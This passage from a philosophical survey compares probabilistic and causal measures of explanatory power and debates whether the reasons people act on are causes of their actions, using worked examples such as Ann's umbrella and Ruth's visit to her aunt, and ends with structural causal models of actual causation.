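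Power also differs from informativity, because it measures how strongly the state of mind a statement describes would lead one to expect the behaviour. On the earlier figures for Sally, the belief that her keys might be in the basket has a power of 0.95, while the vaguer belief that they might be in the kitchen has a power of only 0.43, although it is more likely to be true. Sally's knowledge of her sister's divorce, which gave Anne 5.6 bits of information, has a power of zero if Sally empties baskets no more often when her relatives divorce. The basket belief gives about 0.01 bits to a friend who has been helping with the search, but its power is still 0.95.

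### An umbrella and a pair of boots

Explanatory power thus excludes the divorce, which accuracy and informativity could not do, but it still allows other statements that explain nothing. Suppose Ann hears a forecast of rain on half of all mornings. On those mornings she takes her umbrella with probability 0.9 and, independently, wears boots with probability 0.9. On other mornings each probability is 0.1. One morning she leaves with her umbrella, and someone asks why.

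The probability that she heard the forecast is 0.9 given the umbrella and 0.1 given no umbrella, so the forecast has a power of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. As for the boots, she has both boots and umbrella on 41 percent of mornings (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) and wears boots on 50 percent, so

P(umbrella | boots) = 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82

The probability of boots is likewise 0.82 given the umbrella and 0.18 given no umbrella, and their power is 0.64. But if a flatmate had hidden Ann's shoes and left her only the boots, she would have been no more likely to take the umbrella:

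P(umbrella | do(boots)) = 0.5 = P(umbrella)

Suppose someone asks why Ann took an umbrella. The answer "Because she is wearing boots" may be true and informative, and it makes it much more probable that she took one. It would explain why someone who can see only her feet expects her to have an umbrella, but not why she took it.

The forecast outranks the boots, but weaker causes do not. Suppose Ann takes her umbrella with probability 0.7 on days when she has just had her hair done, and she books her appointments without checking the weather. Having her hair done influences whether she takes the umbrella, but its power is only 0.4. The boots would rank above any cause that makes her taking it less than 82 percent probable.

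Schupbach and Sprenger foresaw this kind of objection. They apply their measure only to potential explanations, meaning hypotheses that would explain the event if they were true, so the boots get no score. They aim to measure how strong an explanation is and take no position on what makes something an explanation. The restriction is reasonable given that aim, but it means that someone has to recognise that the boots are not an explanation before doing the calculation, and they cannot work this out from the probabilities alone.

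### Objections to purely probabilistic measures

Roche and Sober argue that the trouble affects more than one formula. They consider all measures of explanatory power that use only probabilities and meet one condition. The condition is that a hypothesis must have more explanatory power than its rival if the event is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when the rival is true, and less probable when the hypothesis is false than when the rival is false. They say that every purely probabilistic measure proposed so far meets this condition, and they raise four problems for such measures.

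Ann's boots are an instance of what Roche and Sober call the problem of nonexplanations. In their example, X causes Y and Y causes Z, with probabilities chosen so that the effect Z is better evidence of Y than the cause X is. The probability of Y is 0.522 with Z and 0.301 without it, compared with 0.467 with X and 0.414 without it. Every measure in their class therefore gives Z more power than X to explain Y, although effects do not explain their causes.

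Restricting the measure to potential explanations would avoid this false result. Roche and Sober reply that the measure would then miss the plain truth that X explains Y better than Z does. They also ask where such restrictions would stop, since one could declare any counterexample out of bounds. A referee suggested giving every nonexplanation the lowest score, −1. Roche and Sober answer that a fact about the present may allow someone to deduce a past event with certainty. The proposal would give that fact the same score as hypotheses that rule the event out, even though it removes all surprise about the event. The idea of reducing surprise does not justify this low score, which comes from a separate judgement that the present does not explain the past.

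The problem of explanatory irrelevance arises when someone adds idle details to a real explanation. Salmon and Kyburg seem to hold that one such detail ruins it. Roche and Sober claim only that irrelevant additions sometimes weaken an explanation, for example when someone attaches a giant, complicated irrelevance to a short and telling hypothesis. On Schupbach and Sprenger's measure, such additions never weaken it, because one of their seven conditions is that adding a statistically independent detail to a hypothesis leaves its power unchanged. "Because she heard the forecast and knows that George Washington was the first president" scores 0.8, the same as the forecast alone. Irrelevant additions to the event being explained do lower the score. For example, Einstein's atomic theory has less power to explain the motion of suspended particles together with the mating season of a tree frog than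 to explain the motion alone, which Schupbach and Sprenger count as an advantage of their measure.

Some purely probabilistic measures do give a lower score when someone adds an irrelevant detail to the hypothesis. One of them, P(e | h) − P(e | not h), also gives Ann's forecast a score of 0.8. Adding that a coin landed heads that morning lowers the score to 0.53. Adding that Ann knows about Washington, which is 99 percent probable, lowers it only to 0.79. Both details are wholly irrelevant, so the size of the drop reflects how improbable the added detail is, not how irrelevant.

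Another objection is temporal shallowness. One answer to why a window broke is that a baseball hit it at 65 miles an hour. A longer answer is that you threw a baseball, which hit it at 65 miles an hour. Roche and Sober think the longer answer explains more, but they prove that no measure in their class can give it a higher score. Given that the ball hit the window at that speed, the throw does not change the probability that the window broke. Similarly, "Ann heard the forecast, so she expected rain" cannot have more explanatory power than "Ann expected rain" if the forecast affects the umbrella only through her expectation.

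Some philosophers reply that a fuller explanation is not always better, because it may be harder to understand. Roche and Sober agree but point out that neither answer about the window is hard to follow. They also have some sympathy for the view that the better answer depends on what the questioner wants. But they object that, on these measures, the longer answer can never be more powerful.

The remaining problem is causes that interfere with each other. Suppose smoking and inhaling asbestos each raise the risk of lung cancer but partly cancel each other out. The risk is 5 percent with neither, 35 percent with one and 25 percent with both. A tenth of people smoke and, independently, a tenth inhale asbestos. Jones did both and has cancer. On Schupbach and Sprenger's measure, the explanation that cites only smoking has a power of 0.63, and the one that cites both smoking and asbestos has a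 power of 0.48. Roche and Sober compare citing only smoking to a prosecutor's case that leaves out the evidence of innocence. The philosopher Paul Humphreys would say that only contributing causes explain an outcome, although one must also know the counteracting causes to understand it fully. Roche and Sober suspect there is no real difference between explaining an outcome and enabling someone to understand it.

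A defender of the measures could accept the results about the window and the cancer, and hold that explanatory power is just the reduction of surprise. Schupbach and Sprenger cite Hempel and the philosopher Charles Peirce as precedents for this view. Roche and Sober respond that Hempel wanted an objective account without reference to puzzled individuals, and that the passage from Peirce is about how people arrive at hypotheses. This weakens the historical case, but they allow that someone could support the view in another way. Schupbach and Sprenger also claim to capture only one familiar sense of explanatory power. The window and cancer objections therefore show that the measure leaves out something people may want from an explanation, not that it mismeasures surprise. The boots are a more serious problem because they reduce surprise but explain nothing.

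### Computing power under intervention

*Causal Explanatory Power* (Eva and Stern, 2017) keeps Schupbach and Sprenger's formula but replaces the hypothesis c with do(c). The formula then measures how much less surprising the event would be if someone made c happen, so there is no need to exclude the boots in advance. Eva and Stern compare this to scales that read zero when there is nothing to weigh. The table gives the results for Ann's umbrella, whose overall probability is 0.5.

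| What someone cites | Probability of umbrella if observed | Probability if set by intervention | Power if observed | Power if set by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She heard the forecast | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| She is wearing boots | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 |
| She has just had her hair done | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| She heard the forecast and knows about Washington | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

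The change also helps when a cause is uncorrelated with its effect. Eva and Stern imagine a gene that makes people more likely to smoke and less likely to develop lung cancer. Its protective effect could exactly offset the harm from smoking, so that smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. Smoking would then have no explanatory power under the original measure. But making people smoke regardless of their genes would raise the cancer rate, so smoking has positive explanatory power under the revised measure.

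The probabilities in the revised measure come from a model of the causal system rather than from the listener's current beliefs, since she may already know that both the cause and the effect occurred. Her other knowledge also enters the calculation through interventions. Eva and Stern use dominoes to show why. Dominoes 1, 2 and 3 stand in a row, and domino 4 stands to one side, where it can knock over 2 or 3. Someone knows that 2 fell and asks why 3 fell. Domino 1 can affect 3 only through 2, so citing its fall should add nothing to the explanation. But if she updates on the fall of 2 by Bayes's rule, learning that 1 fell gives her less reason to think that 4 fell, and therefore less reason to expect 3 to fall. Treating domino 2 as if someone had pushed it over removes this false connection, because its fall is then no evidence about 1 or 4.

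The repair still does not fully settle the case of the pills. For the listener who knows Jones only as a name on a list, making Jones take the pills would guarantee that Jones avoids pregnancy, so the pills have the maximum power of 1. They stop making a difference to the probability only when she learns that Jones is a man. Eva and Stern accept that how much a cause explains depends on what someone knows, but they hold that its influence on the event does not.

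Their measure relies heavily on causal relevance, because it requires a causal model and gives a score of zero to anything that has no influence in that model. It keeps Hempel's idea as a way to rank causes, so the strongest explanation is the cause that would make the event most expected. This solves only one of Roche and Sober's four problems, the one about nonexplanations. As the table shows, adding Washington still does not lower an explanation's score. Smoking alone still ranks above smoking with asbestos, and a recent cause still has the advantage over an earlier one.

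### Adding the causal history

Eva and Stern discuss the advantage of recent causes through a story about a girl, Ettie, who asks her father why her team lost a football match. He answers that they were losing by fifty points when the fourth quarter started, but Ettie is not satisfied until he adds that the best player was injured in the opening minutes. The deficit has more explanatory power than the injury because it makes the defeat more certain. Eva and Stern suggest that the injury may be a deeper explanation, and that depth is separate from power. They also think that Ettie's question changed after the first answer, from why the team lost to why it was so far behind.

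Kinney, in *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, builds depth into the measure instead. The proposal combines two ideas that philosophers often accept together, that a causal explanation is better when it gives more of the event's causal history and when its causes would allow someone to predict the event. Kinney sets five conditions. Power must depend only on the probability of e, its probability under do(c), and how close the causes are to the event. It must be a ratio of the simplest possible form, and it must be zero when the intervention leaves the probability unchanged. At a given distance, it must rise with the difference the intervention makes. For a given rise in probability, it must be greater for more distant causes. Kinney proves that any measure meeting all five conditions has the form

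[P(e | do(c)) − P(e)] / [P(e | do(c)) + P(e) + α × proximity]

Proximity is 0 for the causes farthest from the event in the causal diagram and approaches 1 for causes near it. The parameter α > 0 sets how much distance matters.

In Kinney's version of Ettie's match, the team has a 30 percent chance of losing, which rises to 80 percent if someone brings about the injury and 99 percent if someone brings about the deficit. The diagram has two steps, from the injury to the deficit and from the deficit to the defeat, so proximity is 0 for the injury and 0.5 for the deficit. The injury scores 0.45 whatever α is. The deficit scores nearly 0.53 when α is close to 0 but 0.39 when α is 1. The injury is the better explanation when α exceeds 0.456.

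The theorem does not determine α, and Kinney suggests that experiments could show how people trade distance against prediction. The result also depends on how many steps the modeller includes in the diagram. Suppose the modeller adds a step between the injury and the fourth-quarter deficit, such as falling behind in the second quarter, without changing any probability or anything about the match itself. The proximity of the deficit rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With α at 0.4, the deficit's score falls from 0.46 to 0.44 while the injury's stays at 0.45, so the injury replaces the deficit as the better explanation.

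Kinney also proves that, where the causes make the event more probable, going back one more step and citing all the causes at that step always increases power. This gives the result that Roche and Sober wanted for the baseball, but it provides no reason to stop going back. An account of Ann's umbrella would keep improving as it went back from the forecast to the weather satellite and the satellite's launch. Kinney does not expect the measure to match intuition everywhere and offers it for cases in which causal history and prediction matter.

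The problems of irrelevant details and interfering causes remain. Ann's knowledge of Washington does not affect her umbrella, so mentioning it changes neither the probability nor the distance. Kinney nonetheless gives causal relevance a larger role than Eva and Stern do. They use causal structure to determine which probabilities to compare. In Kinney's measure, two causes that make the event equally probable can still differ in explanatory power because they occupy different places in the causal diagram, so the reduction in surprise is no longer enough even to rank genuine causes.

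## What makes a reason the one the agent acted on?

Eva and Stern's measure and Kinney's both start from a finished diagram of what causes what. When someone acts on purpose, drawing that diagram can be the hard part, because she may have several reasons for her action but act on only one of them.

Suppose Ruth visits her aunt, who is lonely. Ruth wants to cheer her aunt up and believes that a visit would do it. She also knows that her aunt is about to rewrite her will, hopes to be in it, and believes that a visit would help. She goes for the sake of the will. A friend who explains the visit by saying that Ruth wants to cheer her aunt up reports a real desire, perhaps one the listener didn't know about. The desire makes the visit sensible, and people who have it probably visit their aunts more often than people who don't, but it isn't why Ruth went.

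Donald Davidson made the best-known argument about such cases in a 1963 paper, which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Most philosophers at the time denied that reasons cause actions, according to a review of *Reasons and Causes* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Davidson argued that they do, and his view, now called causalism, has since become the standard one.

### From "and" to "because"

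For Davidson, a reason for acting combines a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind with a belief that the action is of that kind. The pro attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing fancy. A reason supports an action only under some descriptions. Davidson imagines flipping a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerting a prowler. The two are the same action, but his desire for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler.

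Ruth has two reasons in this sense, and both support the visit under the same description. Compare two statements about her:

- Ruth visited her aunt, and she hoped to be in the will and thought a visit would help.
- Ruth visited her aunt because she hoped to be in the will and thought a visit would help.

Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Ruth might have had another reason to go and still have gone purely out of kindness. Saying that she went for a particular reason must therefore add something to saying that she had that reason and went. Davidson proposes that it adds causation, so that the reason Ruth acted on is the one that caused her to go.

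Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, describes Davidson's argument as an inference to the best explanation. Davidson did not prove that only causation could turn "and" into "because", but he challenged anyone who denies that reasons are causes to find another way to distinguish the reason Ruth acted on from the one she merely had.

Davidson also had to show that reasons can be causes. Some critics objected that desires are states, whereas causes are events. He answered that people often cite states as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He added that there is usually also a recent event that could be the cause. A driver who signals a turn, for example, has just noticed the turning.

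Other critics said that causes require laws, and that no strict law connects hopes of a legacy with visits to aunts. Davidson replied that a causal claim requires only that some law covers the two events under some description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of the *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. The law covering Ruth's visit may be neurological, which raises the question of whether brain states displace beliefs as causes.

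A third group pointed out that people usually know their own reasons without evidence, which is not how they learn about causes. Davidson agreed that they usually need no evidence but noted that they can still be wrong. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning. If so, the agent does not have the final say about which reason they acted on.

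### Reasons as answers to a special "Why?"

Davidson was arguing against philosophers such as Elizabeth Anscombe and A. I. Melden. According to Anscombe, an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. If a loud bang makes Ruth drop her cup, the bang explains why she dropped it but was not her reason for dropping it.

Melden thought that a reason explains an action by showing what the action is. When we learn that a driver is about to turn, we can see his raised arm as a signal, and Melden held that causal explanation is irrelevant to this kind of understanding. Davidson accepted that giving a reason redescribes the action, but he denied that this makes causes unnecessary. A driver might know that he ought to signal but raise his arm to wave to a friend. Calling the movement a signal already assumes that the turn was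 his reason for raising his arm.

Kietzmann finds a better answer in what Anscombe called practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are doing and why, without observing themselves or inferring it. On this account, the reason Ruth acts on is the one that forms part of her practical knowledge. She knows that she is visiting to get into the will, and her desire to cheer her aunt up is not part of that knowledge. Anscombe described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", but Kietzmann takes her to mean mainly that it makes the action the kind of action it is, not that it sets the action off.

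Davidson objected that people can act intentionally without knowing that they are succeeding. Someone who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may doubt that the tenth is legible and still be making it intentionally. Kietzmann regards this as a marginal case, since people can usually check their work and try again.

Self-deception is a greater problem for the view that the reason an agent acts on is the one he takes himself to be acting on. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble. He sincerely believes that he is doing it to help her, but his true motive is to appear generous. On this view, his reason has to be to help Betty. Davidson can say that the desire to appear generous caused the gift, while the desire to help only made it look sensible.

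To deal with such cases, Kietzmann draws on the later view of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who held that the reason someone acted on is the one that gives the best understanding of the action. The agent's own account carries great weight, but so do the agent's character, opinions and other actions. An outsider who knows Adrian well may therefore be right to contradict him. If Adrian comes to agree, then on von Wright's view he has connected his action with his motives in a new way that fits more of the facts of his life, rather than discovered a hidden causal link.

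Kietzmann sees this as a strong objection to Davidson. When people decide why Adrian gave the money, they don't check for a causal link, so causation seems unnecessary to the explanation. But the evidence for a claim can differ from what makes it true. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash, but an infection makes the diagnosis true. Causalists can likewise treat Adrian's character and history as evidence of what caused him to give.

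Von Wright claims, more boldly, that there is no further fact for this evidence to reveal. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru criticises more recent philosophers who hold similar views. If motives depend on interpretation, two observers with different information could make best sense of the same action in different ways, and neither would be wrong. Interpretation would then be a poor basis for judging whether someone stole from greed or need.

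### Explanation by purpose

George Wilson and Scott Sehon accept that there are facts about why people act but deny that these are causal facts. They explain an action by its purpose, so they would say that Ruth visited in order to get into the will. On Wilson's account, an action is intentional if the agent does it in order to achieve something. The lecture notes *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* observe that Davidson would probably see this as an early stage of his own theory. He would then analyse "in order to" in terms of beliefs and desires causing the action in the right way. Wilson and Sehon deny that any such analysis is possible.

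In *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, Löhrer (2016) defends a version of Sehon's view and explains how an interpreter can identify an agent's purpose. The interpreter looks for a goal that the behaviour is an excellent way to achieve and that is the most valuable one it could serve. Both must be judged in light of a plausible theory of the agent's other mental states and circumstances. Suppose a student presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes the paper she is about to submit. Pressing the key is a very good way to delete the file, but anyone who knows how much the paper matters to her will conclude that she pressed it by mistake.

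Claims about purpose also imply claims about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If Ruth went to get into the will, learning that her aunt had already signed it would, other things being equal, have kept her at home. She would have sent flowers instead if she had thought they would work better. If she went to cheer her aunt up, learning that the will was signed would have made no difference.

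Löhrer answers Davidson's challenge by saying that Ruth acted for the sake of the will because she directed her behaviour towards that end. Löhrer and Sehon take this to be a basic fact that nobody can reduce to causes. Each side can therefore name a fact that makes one reason the one Ruth acted on, and Löhrer calls the result a stalemate. Causalists are also no better placed to find out which reason it was, because they cannot observe the causal chain from Ruth's hopes to her arrival at her aunt's door.

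Causalists have the simpler theory, since they use the same relation to explain Ruth's visit and a collapsing bridge. Löhrer accepts this but thinks a second kind of explanation is justified because attempts to reduce purposes to causes have failed. Sehon argues that if everyday explanations of behaviour were causal, everyday psychology would be reducible to physical science, which he thinks it is not. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, replies that many of these explanations are causal, but in a different sense from those of physical science. Davidson, too, combined causalism with the view that no strict laws cover events described in psychological terms.

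Carl Ginet holds that an intention accompanying the action determines which reason the agent acts on. His answer does not need basic facts about purpose. If Ruth, while visiting, intends the visit to get her into the will, then getting into the will is her reason for visiting, whether or not the intention caused her to go. Capraru is a causalist but thinks that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have all met Davidson's challenge.

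### Causalist replies

The causalist Alfred Mele disagrees. Löhrer quotes Mele's example of Al, who has two reasons to mow his lawn this morning. He wants to mow it this week and finds this morning convenient, and he wants to get revenge on a neighbour who recently woke him by mowing at dawn. Al mows for only one of these reasons. Mele proposes that acting in order to achieve something is a causal matter. On his account, Al mows in order to get revenge if and only if his desire for revenge, and his belief that mowing will provide it, cause him to mow.

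Mele also argues that having a purpose and behaving in a way that would achieve it are not enough for intentional action. If signals from Mars took over a man's body and moved it just as he meant to move it, his body would do what he wanted, but he wouldn't be doing anything. A defender of purposes could reply that the man is not directing his movements, because they would have continued even if he had changed his mind. This seems right, but asking whether the movements would have changed with his purposes is very close to asking whether his purposes caused them.

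Capraru offers a new challenge in place of Davidson's. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons better than chance. We would expect this if reasons cause actions, but otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence. Wilson considered it a fundamental fact about agency that people do not try to do something unless they think it might serve some aim. Capraru replies that rational behaviour has ordinary explanations. For example, someone short of sleep may eat a whole pie meant for guests, then eat sensibly the next day after a good night's rest.

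Non-causalists could say that intentions cause actions and that people form them in light of their reasons. Capraru answers that they must then explain why intentions match reasons so well. This is a strong argument that reasons affect behaviour in general, but it doesn't directly settle Ruth's case, because both of her reasons would lead us to expect a visit. One could also accept that her hope of a legacy caused the visit but hold that her purpose made it her reason. Capraru objects that purposes and causes would then have to coincide whenever someone acts for a reason, which would itself need explaining.

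### Causes as presuppositions

O'Brien (2018), in *Action explanation and its presuppositions*, argues against causalism in a different way, starting from what people take for granted when they ask for and give explanations of actions. Causalists hold that the mental states that explain an action have both rational and causal features. O'Brien argues that when the rational features explain the action, the causal features are only presupposed, whereas in a causal explanation they would have to do some of the explaining. O'Brien concludes that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is not causal explanation.

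Ruth's case shows the appeal of this view. Someone who asks why she went probably already assumes that something on her mind led her to go, and wants to know what made going seem worthwhile to her. "She hopes to be in the will" answers that question, and adding that the hope caused the visit would not improve the answer.

However, many ordinary causal explanations also leave causation unstated. "There was ice on the road" explains a skid, although it doesn't mention that the ice caused it. Even when causation is only presupposed, it can determine which answers are correct. If the listener assumes that the speaker will name whatever led Ruth to go, mentioning her desire to cheer her aunt up would be misleading. O'Brien's argument therefore matters more for how we classify explanations of action than for how we choose between them.

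### The climber who lost his grip

Davidson himself described the best-known difficulty for causalism. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do so by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire give him a reason to let go, and they cause his grip to loosen, but he does not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

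Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In other examples, the deviation comes after the agent has acted. Daniel Bennett imagined a man who shoots at his victim and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally, but it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the agent's plan, and the gunman's plan did not include a stampede.

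Armstrong's suggestion doesn't help with the climber, because the problem arises between the climber's thoughts and the movement of his hand. Davidson considered adding that the belief and desire must first cause the climber to want to loosen his hold. But that desire could also unnerve him and make him lose his grip. Davidson despaired of saying exactly how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it.

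Others have tried to complete the theory. Mele imagines beings whose brains block any command to the muscles that comes from nervousness and let through only those that come directly from an intention. If the climber's brain had worked this way, he would not have lost his grip. Löhrer objects that this excludes too much, because people often act intentionally while nervous. A student may do her best in an exam only because her intention to do well has made her nervous. The objection succeeds against a rule that excludes every movement to which nervousness contributed. We could instead exclude only movements in which nervousness had taken over from the intention, which would allow for the student, but we would then have to explain what "taking over" means.

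Another approach, taken by the philosopher Bill Brewer, is to require that the action depend on the reason because the reason makes that action sensible. To test this, suppose a different action were sensible because the climber could release the other man only by squeezing a catch. If he were acting on his desire, he would squeeze it, but if he were unnerved, his hand would open as before. The requirement gives the right result here, but it relies on the idea of a sensible action, so it no longer explains acting for a reason in purely causal terms. It also resembles the claims about what an agent would do in other circumstances that Sehon and Löhrer use to identify a purpose.

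In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) recommends that we stop trying to rescue causal theories. He bases his account on control instead, drawing on Harry Frankfurt's idea that agents guide their actions. This account fits the climber's case, since he had no control over his hand. But control alone does not answer Davidson's challenge, because Ruth is in control of her visit whichever reason she acts on.

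Löhrer considers the failure of these repairs a serious objection to causalism. He adds that "in the right way" is a normative phrase with no place in a scientific account of causes. Davidson gave up his early hope of stating sufficient conditions for intentional action but continued to believe that reasons are causes. This position is consistent, because the climber example shows only that causation is not sufficient for acting on a reason, and it may still be necessary.

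### Implications for the three criteria

Whether accuracy can identify the reason an agent acted on depends on which statement we assess. "Ruth wants to cheer her aunt up" may be true when "Ruth visited her aunt because she wants to cheer her up" is false. Suppose Ruth makes 100 such visits. On 75 of them, she both wants to cheer her aunt up and hopes to be in the will. On 20 she only wants to cheer her aunt up, and on 5 she only hopes to be in the will. When she has both motives, she acts on the hope 60 times and on the wish to cheer her aunt up 15 times.

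| Motive | Visits on which Ruth has it | Visits on which she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to cheer her aunt up | 95 | 35 |
| Hopes to be in the will | 80 | 65 |

"Ruth wants to cheer her aunt up" is the more accurate report of her state of mind, but "Ruth went because of the will" is the more accurate "because" statement. Assessing the accuracy of a "because" statement therefore already involves asking which reason the person acted on. Ying and colleagues need causal relevance as a separate criterion because they assess the accuracy of statements about what a person believes, and such a statement can be accurate without identifying the reason the person acted on.

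Causal relevance doesn't always identify the operative reason either. The climber's desire to be rid of the weight gave him a reason to let go, and it made a great difference to whether his hand opened. But it would be wrong to say that he let go in order to be rid of the weight, because he didn't drop the man on purpose.

The opposite problem arises when someone has a backup reason. Suppose Ruth would have visited to cheer her aunt up if she had not cared about the will. If we intervened to remove her hope of a legacy, she would still have gone, so the hope made no difference to whether she went, although it was her reason for going.

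*Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, by Fritts, defends a non-causal account that faces a similar problem. According to Capraru, Fritts holds that a reason explains an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Fritts considers someone who thinks she is buying eggs for omelettes but is really going to see the egg seller. If the seller were away, it seems she would still go for the eggs. Fritts replies that the omelettes are not motivating her, so something else would also have to change before they could. Capraru offers a harder case. A shopper goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados and never thinks about the yogurt he is running out of, which would have been reason enough to go. Without the discount, he might well have thought of the yogurt and gone anyway.

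Non-causalists can still require an explanation to cite the operative reason, but they must say what makes it operative. The accounts inspired by Anscombe, von Wright and Sehon also point to different evidence. Following Anscombe, we would ask Ruth, although experiments are needed to show how often people cite what really moved them. Following von Wright, we would also consider her character and past, and following Sehon, what she would have done if the will had already been signed. All three may well give the same answer about Ruth, who knows why she went. Adrian would say he gave Betty the money out of friendship, but his past might suggest otherwise, and so might the fact that he would have kept it if nobody were going to hear about the gift.

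## How can causal relevance be measured?

A measure of causal relevance has to handle cases like Ruth's, where a backup motive would have led to the same visit. It also has to grade causes by how relevant they are, because someone who knows several causes of an action still has to choose which to mention.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Halpern and Pearl treat each equation as a separate mechanism that sets the value of one variable from the values of others. Variables whose values come from outside the model are exogenous, and the rest are endogenous. In a simple model of Ruth, L is 1 if she hopes for a legacy and 0 if not, K is 1 if she wants to be kind to her aunt, and V is 1 if she visits. If either motive is enough to make her go,

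V = L or K

The exogenous variables, such as her upbringing and her aunt's wealth, fix L and K.

The equals sign works in one direction only, as when a computer program assigns a value. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value. For example, locking Ruth in her house sets V to 0 without changing her motives. If L is set to 0 instead, she visits in the model only if she wants to be kind.

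Halpern and Pearl use causal equations that express general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, to work out what caused a particular event, such as one fire. Using causal equations to find causes may seem circular, but Halpern and Pearl reply that they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. The result depends on the model, and two similar models can give different answers about whether one event caused another. Halpern and Pearl welcome this because it turns an argument about causes into an argument about which model describes the situation better.

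### Two sufficient reasons

The simplest test for a cause is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when two sufficient causes are present. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this problem. In overdetermination, both causes operate, as when two people fire fatal shots at the same moment. In pre-emption, one cause operates and prevents the other from doing so. Ruth's visit is overdetermined if kindness and the hope of a legacy both moved her. It is a case of pre-emption if she went in the hope of a legacy but would otherwise have gone out of kindness. In both cases she would still have gone without that hope, so the but-for test doesn't count it as a cause.

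Halpern and Pearl's solution is to apply the but-for test under a contingency, which means holding some other variables at chosen values. If Ruth had not wanted to be kind, her hope of a legacy would have decided whether she went, so the hope passes the test. The difficulty is to avoid counting too many motives as causes, because by the same reasoning her wish to be kind would pass even if it were only a backup motive.

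Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, deals with this by allowing variables to be held only at the values they actually had. Under the modified definition, a set of factors caused an event if it meets three conditions:

- The factors and the event all occurred.
- With some other variables held at their actual values, changing the factors would have prevented the event.
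- No smaller set of the factors would do.

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. As Halpern and Pass (2025) show in *Causality Without Causal Models*, the model needs separate variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same argument fails for Billy's throw because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle, and we cannot assume that it missed.

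Ruth's case works in the same way if the model includes how she made up her mind:

Goes for the legacy = L

Goes out of kindness = K and not (goes for the legacy)

V = goes for the legacy or goes out of kindness

In fact, Ruth did not go out of kindness. If we hold that fixed and remove her hope of a legacy, she stays at home, so the hope was a cause. Removing her wish to be kind changes nothing, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. This is the right answer, but it depends on the second equation, which gives the legacy priority. Someone who thought that Ruth went out of kindness would give kindness priority in the equations and get the opposite result. We can use the definition to work out what follows from a view about which reason was operative, but not to find out which view is correct.

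If both motives moved Ruth, the original model with V = L or K is enough. Under the modified definition, the two motives together are the cause and each is part of a cause, whereas under Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions each motive is itself a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the modified sense. Harding and colleagues also treat both factors as causes when an event is overdetermined. In a more recent approach, the philosopher Sander Beckers counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary member of a set of conditions sufficient for the event.

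Beliefs are also hard to handle, because the usual definition covers only variables set to particular values. Halpern and Pass want to be able to say that if someone intervened to make Alice believe a vaccine was effective, she would take it. But "Alice doesn't believe it" may describe many states of mind, from mild doubt to certainty that the vaccine is harmful. Halpern and Pass therefore restate the definition so that it applies to any theory of what would have happened otherwise, including theories that cover beliefs. The user still has to supply that theory and say what Alice would believe instead.

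### Causal necessity and sufficiency

These definitions sort causes from non-causes but do not grade them. Most graded measures start from two probabilities. For a factor C and an action A,

causal necessity = P(not A | do(not C))

causal sufficiency = P(A | do(C))

If Ruth needs both motives to go, each has a necessity of 1, and the sufficiency of each is the probability that the other is present. If either motive alone is enough, each has a sufficiency of 1, and its necessity depends on how much of the actual situation we keep fixed.

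Suppose a neighbour offers Ruth a lift on half of all Sundays, and she goes if the neighbour offers or if she hopes for a legacy. Last Sunday she had both the offer and the hope. A hypothetical intervention removes the hope and simulates the day again, so the neighbour has a 50 percent chance of offering and the necessity of the hope is 0.5. A counterfactual intervention removes the hope but keeps the offer the neighbour actually made. Ruth would still have gone, so the necessity of the hope is zero. Ying and colleagues use hypothetical interventions because they are simpler, and report that the two kinds give nearly the same results for the walks in their game.

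### Unusual causes and usual ones

People single out some necessary causes over others. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but nobody ordinarily says that the oxygen caused it. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) attribute this to oxygen being normal, where normality covers both how common something is and how far it conforms to a rule. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Both groups usually take pens, but only the assistants are allowed to. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem, and in a later study people were less inclined to say so when the professor was allowed to take pens too. Rules can outweigh frequency. Roxborough and Cumby told people that professors always took pens against the rules, while assistants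 never took them despite being allowed to. People still tended to blame the shortage on the professor.

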